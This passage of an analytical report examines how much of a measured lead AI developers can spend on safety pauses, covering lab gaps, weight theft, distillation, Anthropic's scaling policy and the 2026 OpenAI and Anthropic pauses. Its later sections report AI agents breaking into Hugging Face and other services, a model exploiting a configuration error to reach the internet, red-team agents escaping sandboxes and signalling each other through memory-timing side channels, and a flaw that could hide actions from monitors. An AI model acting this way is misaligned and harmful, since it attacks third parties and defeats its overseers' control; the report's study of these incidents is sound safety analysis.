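| 4 months, 8 points; 6 months on best estimates | Average lag on the ECI, by Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models |
| 4–7 months | Lag on cyber tasks, by UK AISI, in The Decoder | Before the Kimi K3 tests of July 2026 | Leading models and open models |
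| 2.7% | Leaderboard ratings in Stanford's AI Index, in Caixin Global | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 |
| About 3% | LiveBench scores, in The Business Times | October 2026 | Anthropic's best model and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| 6–7 months | Epoch estimate, cited by Ahmed | November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 |

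## How much of a measured lead can be spent, and how much has been

The measured gaps, mostly between two and seven months, are between released models. A developer planning a pause needs to know how soon a rival could match its best internal model, which could be much sooner than the public gap suggests, or later. The developer also has to leave some of that time for its AIs to use after handoff.

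### Models that companies keep to themselves

Companies finish models before they release them, sometimes by months. The real lead is the gap between the two releases, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the rival held back its own. Suppose a leader releases a model three months before its rival releases an equally good one. If the leader had held its model for four months and the rival for one, the leader was six months ahead. If the leader had held its model for one month and the rival for four, they finished at the same time.

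Public scores on 1 September 2026 put OpenAI slightly behind Anthropic. OpenAI's best model in those scores was GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, but the company already had a stronger, unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It began rolling out the model as GPT-6 Astra within days of the September measurement.

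Anthropic has also held models back. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos from February to June. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which has a similar estimated score, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had Mythos by the end of February, it had the model at least 54 days before OpenAI's release. Outsiders would also need to know when OpenAI finished GPT-5.5 Pro to work out the real lead.

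Public scores may become a less reliable measure of a developer's lead as companies grow more cautious. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic recently suspended the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one. Rivals could underestimate Anthropic as a result, but Anthropic can't see their unreleased models either. A developer that believes it is four months ahead might be only one month ahead, and might not find out until a rival releases a better model during the pause.

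### Theft and copying

A leader that has stopped raising capabilities loses nearly all of its lead if a rival steals its weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. The rival may also be able to use the stolen model to speed up its own research, though it would still need enough chips to run many copies and engineers who could improve on the model.

Theft of methods shrinks a lead less suddenly, because the rival still has to build and train its own model. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the systems Google uses to train large AI models. Secrets like these can save a rival months of experiments. Better security can't stop knowledge from spreading through publications and job changes, as Harms pointed out.

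A company can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The US House of Representatives' committee on China had concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably distilled US models unlawfully.

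Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and neither finding shows how many months distillation saved them. Outputs also contain much less information than weights. A developer can use outputs to train a model to imitate good answers, but they don't directly reveal how the leader trained its model or ran its research.

As the AI 2040 roadmap notes, a pause also slows a rival that depends on copying, provided that the other US developers slow down too. Suppose a rival is seven months behind and gets 40% of its progress from the leader's outputs and methods. If the leader stopped producing anything new, the rival would slow to 60% of its former speed once it had used everything already available. At that speed, it would need almost 12 months to close the gap. Holding a model back has a similar effect, because rivals then can't copy its answers.

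Protecting its weights was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave for delaying its next model by at least six weeks. The delay could be a good use of its lead even if it produced no alignment research. If Anthropic were seven months ahead of China, theft of the weights would erase that lead, so a six-week delay would save as much expected lead as it used if it reduced the chance of theft by about 20 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the harm thieves could do with the model, which would strengthen the case for the delay.

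### A faster rival, or one without enough chips

A lead measured in months assumes that research continues at its past speed. AI researchers could double a rival's speed, and a rival seven months behind would then need only three and a half months to reach the leader's current position. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI.

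The rival may not speed up as soon as the leader pauses. If it worked at today's pace for two months and then doubled its speed, it would catch up after four and a half months. The rival's AIs might be weaker than the leader's at first, but they would improve during the pause while the leader's stayed at the same general capability.

AI researchers also need a lot of computing power. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day to run agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A company with few chips would have to choose between running agents like these, training its next model and serving its customers.

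US export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips, which may lengthen the US lead. If the leader needs three months for a training run and its rival has a third as much computing power, the same run would take the rival nine months. The real difference would probably be smaller, because the rival might find a more efficient method, rent chips abroad or smuggle them. The controls also do not slow rival companies in the US.

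The table starts from a seven-month lead and reserves one month of it for the AIs after handoff. Redwood Research guessed that one month might be enough. The cases are invented examples.

| What happens when the leader pauses | Months until a rival catches up | Usable months |
|---|---|---|
| The rival continues at today's pace | 7 | 6 |
| The rival progresses twice as fast | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| The rival progresses twice as fast and copies half of what it lacks | 1.75 | 0.75 |
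| A shortage of chips halves the rival's speed | 14 | 13 |
| A different rival, one month behind, continues at today's pace | 1 | 0 |
| The rival steals the leader's best weights and can run them | About 0 | 0 |

### The nearest rival sets the deadline

A seven-month lead over China does little for a US company if another US company is a few weeks behind and doesn't pause. Going by the public scores, if Anthropic had paused alone on 1 September, it would have had less than a month before OpenAI caught up. If OpenAI had paused too, they would have had about 4.4 months before Moonshot AI caught up.

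Adding Google to the agreement would have given them almost no extra time, because Google and Moonshot were about equally far behind. Even if every US company had joined, Moonshot would still have caught up in 4.4 months. These figures ignore unreleased models, including Astra, and assume that the followers advance at the leader's past pace. They still suggest that two companies could gain most of the time available to the whole US industry, at least when the others are as far behind as they were in September.

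An agreement would be harder to keep if a company had recently fallen behind. The leaders would be asking it to accept being behind, or to stop only once it had caught up. They might be able to offer it access to their models or a share of the profits, much as OpenBrain gives concessions to its competitors in AI 2027.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei argued that coordination could give them time for alignment work while preserving their commercial positions and the United States' lead. He hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is longer than any of the measured leads. But some useful kinds of coordination would need government support, because competition law can make it risky for companies to agree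 among themselves to slow down.

OpenAI's leaders have expressed similar hopes. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards, Kahn reports. In the same essay, Pachocki said the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences. A company that accepts this argument might slow down with its rivals but would be reluctant to let any of them get ahead.

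Legislative proposals that Amodei published on 30 November would apply the same limits to all the leading US companies. One proposal would make a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and regulators could extend the wait. Two such waits would total four to six months, close to the measured gap with China. They would set companies back by less than that, because companies could keep using their older models for capabilities research.

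Suppose older models make capabilities progress twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model would make it three times as fast. Waiting 60 days to use the new model then sets the company back by 20 days of progress at the new speed, and waiting 90 days sets it back by 30. If new models brought larger increases in speed, as they might near full automation of AI research, each wait would set the company back further. Waiting would also give people more time to study the new model before it sped up other work.

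### The lead condition in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy used to commit the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 makes pausing depend partly on competitors.

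Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the lead condition applies when Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then has to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It promises to delay development and deployment as needed to do this, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

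Anthropic's working definition of a highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, into one year. In April, Anthropic clarified that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). METR's November estimate looks close to that threshold, but it covers only well-specified tasks and compares Anthropic's pace with that of a year earlier rather than the 2018–2024 average, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

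The policy doesn't define "soon" or give a number of months for a "significant lead". Anthropic also needs clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models before the commitment applies, and it is unlikely to have much. If US companies are usually two or three months apart, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the condition has never held.

The wording also lets Anthropic keep part of its lead. If Anthropic considered a three-month lead significant and was seven months ahead, it would have to delay for up to four months and could then continue. The AI 2040 roadmap similarly advises keeping some lead for after handoff, although Anthropic's clause is about competition and doesn't mention a handoff.

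Under a second commitment, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections at least match theirs. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay when a close competitor is careless, which is when Anthropic would be most likely to lose its position by stopping.

Anthropic defends this by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is strongest when the lead is very short. A company with a lead of several months could use some of it and stay ahead, which is why the commitment exists. But Anthropic decides for itself how long its lead is, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that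 the lead is short.

The change worried people who had understood the old policy as an unconditional promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, acknowledges that Anthropic had let them get that impression. The post notes that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. So the old promise was also weaker than it looked, though dropping it would at least have been public. Under the new clause, Anthropic can decide that it lacks a significant lead without changing the policy.

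The April update also made clear that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI slowed down in the summer because its agents broke into Hugging Face in July and also attacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored these tasks one by one as it judged them safe.

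OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company's largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout.

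OpenAI used much of the time for security. It isolated the environments where models run code, cut more of them off from the internet and removed shared services that an attacker could exploit. It also expanded its monitoring of models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to other AIs, which look at what the model did and why. If people can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert, they are supposed to pause the model's work.

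Some of the changes were alignment work. OpenAI began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, to make models more honest about what they had done and less likely to exploit mistakes in how they were graded. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. But OpenAI didn't say how much of the two weeks it spent on alignment.

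The pause may even have delayed some alignment research. In mid-August OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of training and evaluation tasks involving Astra to more secure systems, though it was moving the safety and alignment tasks first. Researchers who need to study the newest model can't do much while the company keeps it switched off. A developer that plans to use its lead for alignment should therefore secure its systems before the pause starts.

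Monitoring also uses computing power continuously. OpenAI put the amount at roughly 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models. If the company had no spare chips and monitored everything, it would have to run about 17% fewer agents. If progress fell by the same proportion, a year of monitoring would reduce its lead by two months, more than both of its pauses together. The actual loss is probably smaller, since OpenAI doesn't monitor all its work this way and progress depends on other things too. If its rivals adopted similar monitoring, it might lose no lead.

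OpenAI stopped again after a research model used a configuration error on 20 September to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It announced this only on 23 October.

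This second pause was mostly for security repairs. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and in OpenAI's own services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. In another test, agents in separate environments passed information to each other through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory.

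OpenAI now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access. It called this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. So OpenAI restarted because it had made escape harder and believed its monitors would notice an attempt, not because it had shown that its models would no longer try to escape. Such containment could protect a developer while it does alignment research, but it becomes less reliable as models get better at finding flaws.

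In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's first slowdown followed its own cyber incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations during badly configured tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Other training could continue.

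A longer delay began in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic will delay pretraining further if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security in January. The delay was still in progress in early December.

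Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October, had described a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. It seems likely that weight security was at least as important a reason as alignment.

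Anthropic has done some work on both security and alignment. For security, it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. For alignment, it is revising its reinforcement learning environments and its pretraining data, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. The alignment changes could affect the goals the next model learns, whereas better security mainly limits what people or AIs can do with the model.

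Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and is moving over 100 more. This could matter more than the delay. 150 people would do about 17 person-years of work in six weeks, but 150 person-years if they stayed for a year. Moving them also takes people away from capabilities research, so Anthropic could keep giving up some of its lead after pretraining starts.

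For a trial period, when a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. In the earlier example, where a new model raises the speed of capabilities progress from two to three times the pace without AI, a 14-day wait sets progress back by less than five days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

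| Pause | Length | What stopped | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two weeks; longer for its largest run | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Security and monitoring, with some changes to alignment training |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Security repairs |
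| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Several weeks | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to at least January 2027 | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | Protecting weights and improving alignment |

None of these was the kind of pause described in Plan C. Neither company stopped raising capabilities altogether or claimed to be preparing for a handoff. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, while the shortest pause in Greenblatt's version of Plan C is two months.

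### How much lead the pauses cost

OpenAI said its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how many months it had lost. It still began rolling out Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing the first pause. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the pause delayed Astra or mainly the models that follow.

The median time another US company has taken to match a leading model is 3.4 months. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about 40% of a lead that long, about 70% of a two-month lead, and about 20% of a 6.6-month lead. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over China rarely exceeds 6–12 months.

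These percentages are upper limits for a delay of exactly six weeks, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei expects this research to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. For example, if researchers find a better training method in December, the model they start training in January could be better than the one they would have started in November.

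Outsiders can't check the delay either. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for the original date and the new one. The blogger still believes some delay did occur, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Amodei sees evaluators with employee-like access as the way to verify commitments like this one, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

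The clearest statement that a company lost some of its lead is Amodei's about Mythos. He wrote that by holding the model back until June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic was delaying the release, so it could have kept developing and using its models in the meantime. The delay shortened the period in which it could sell a better model than its competitors had, without necessarily adding time for alignment work.

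In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.
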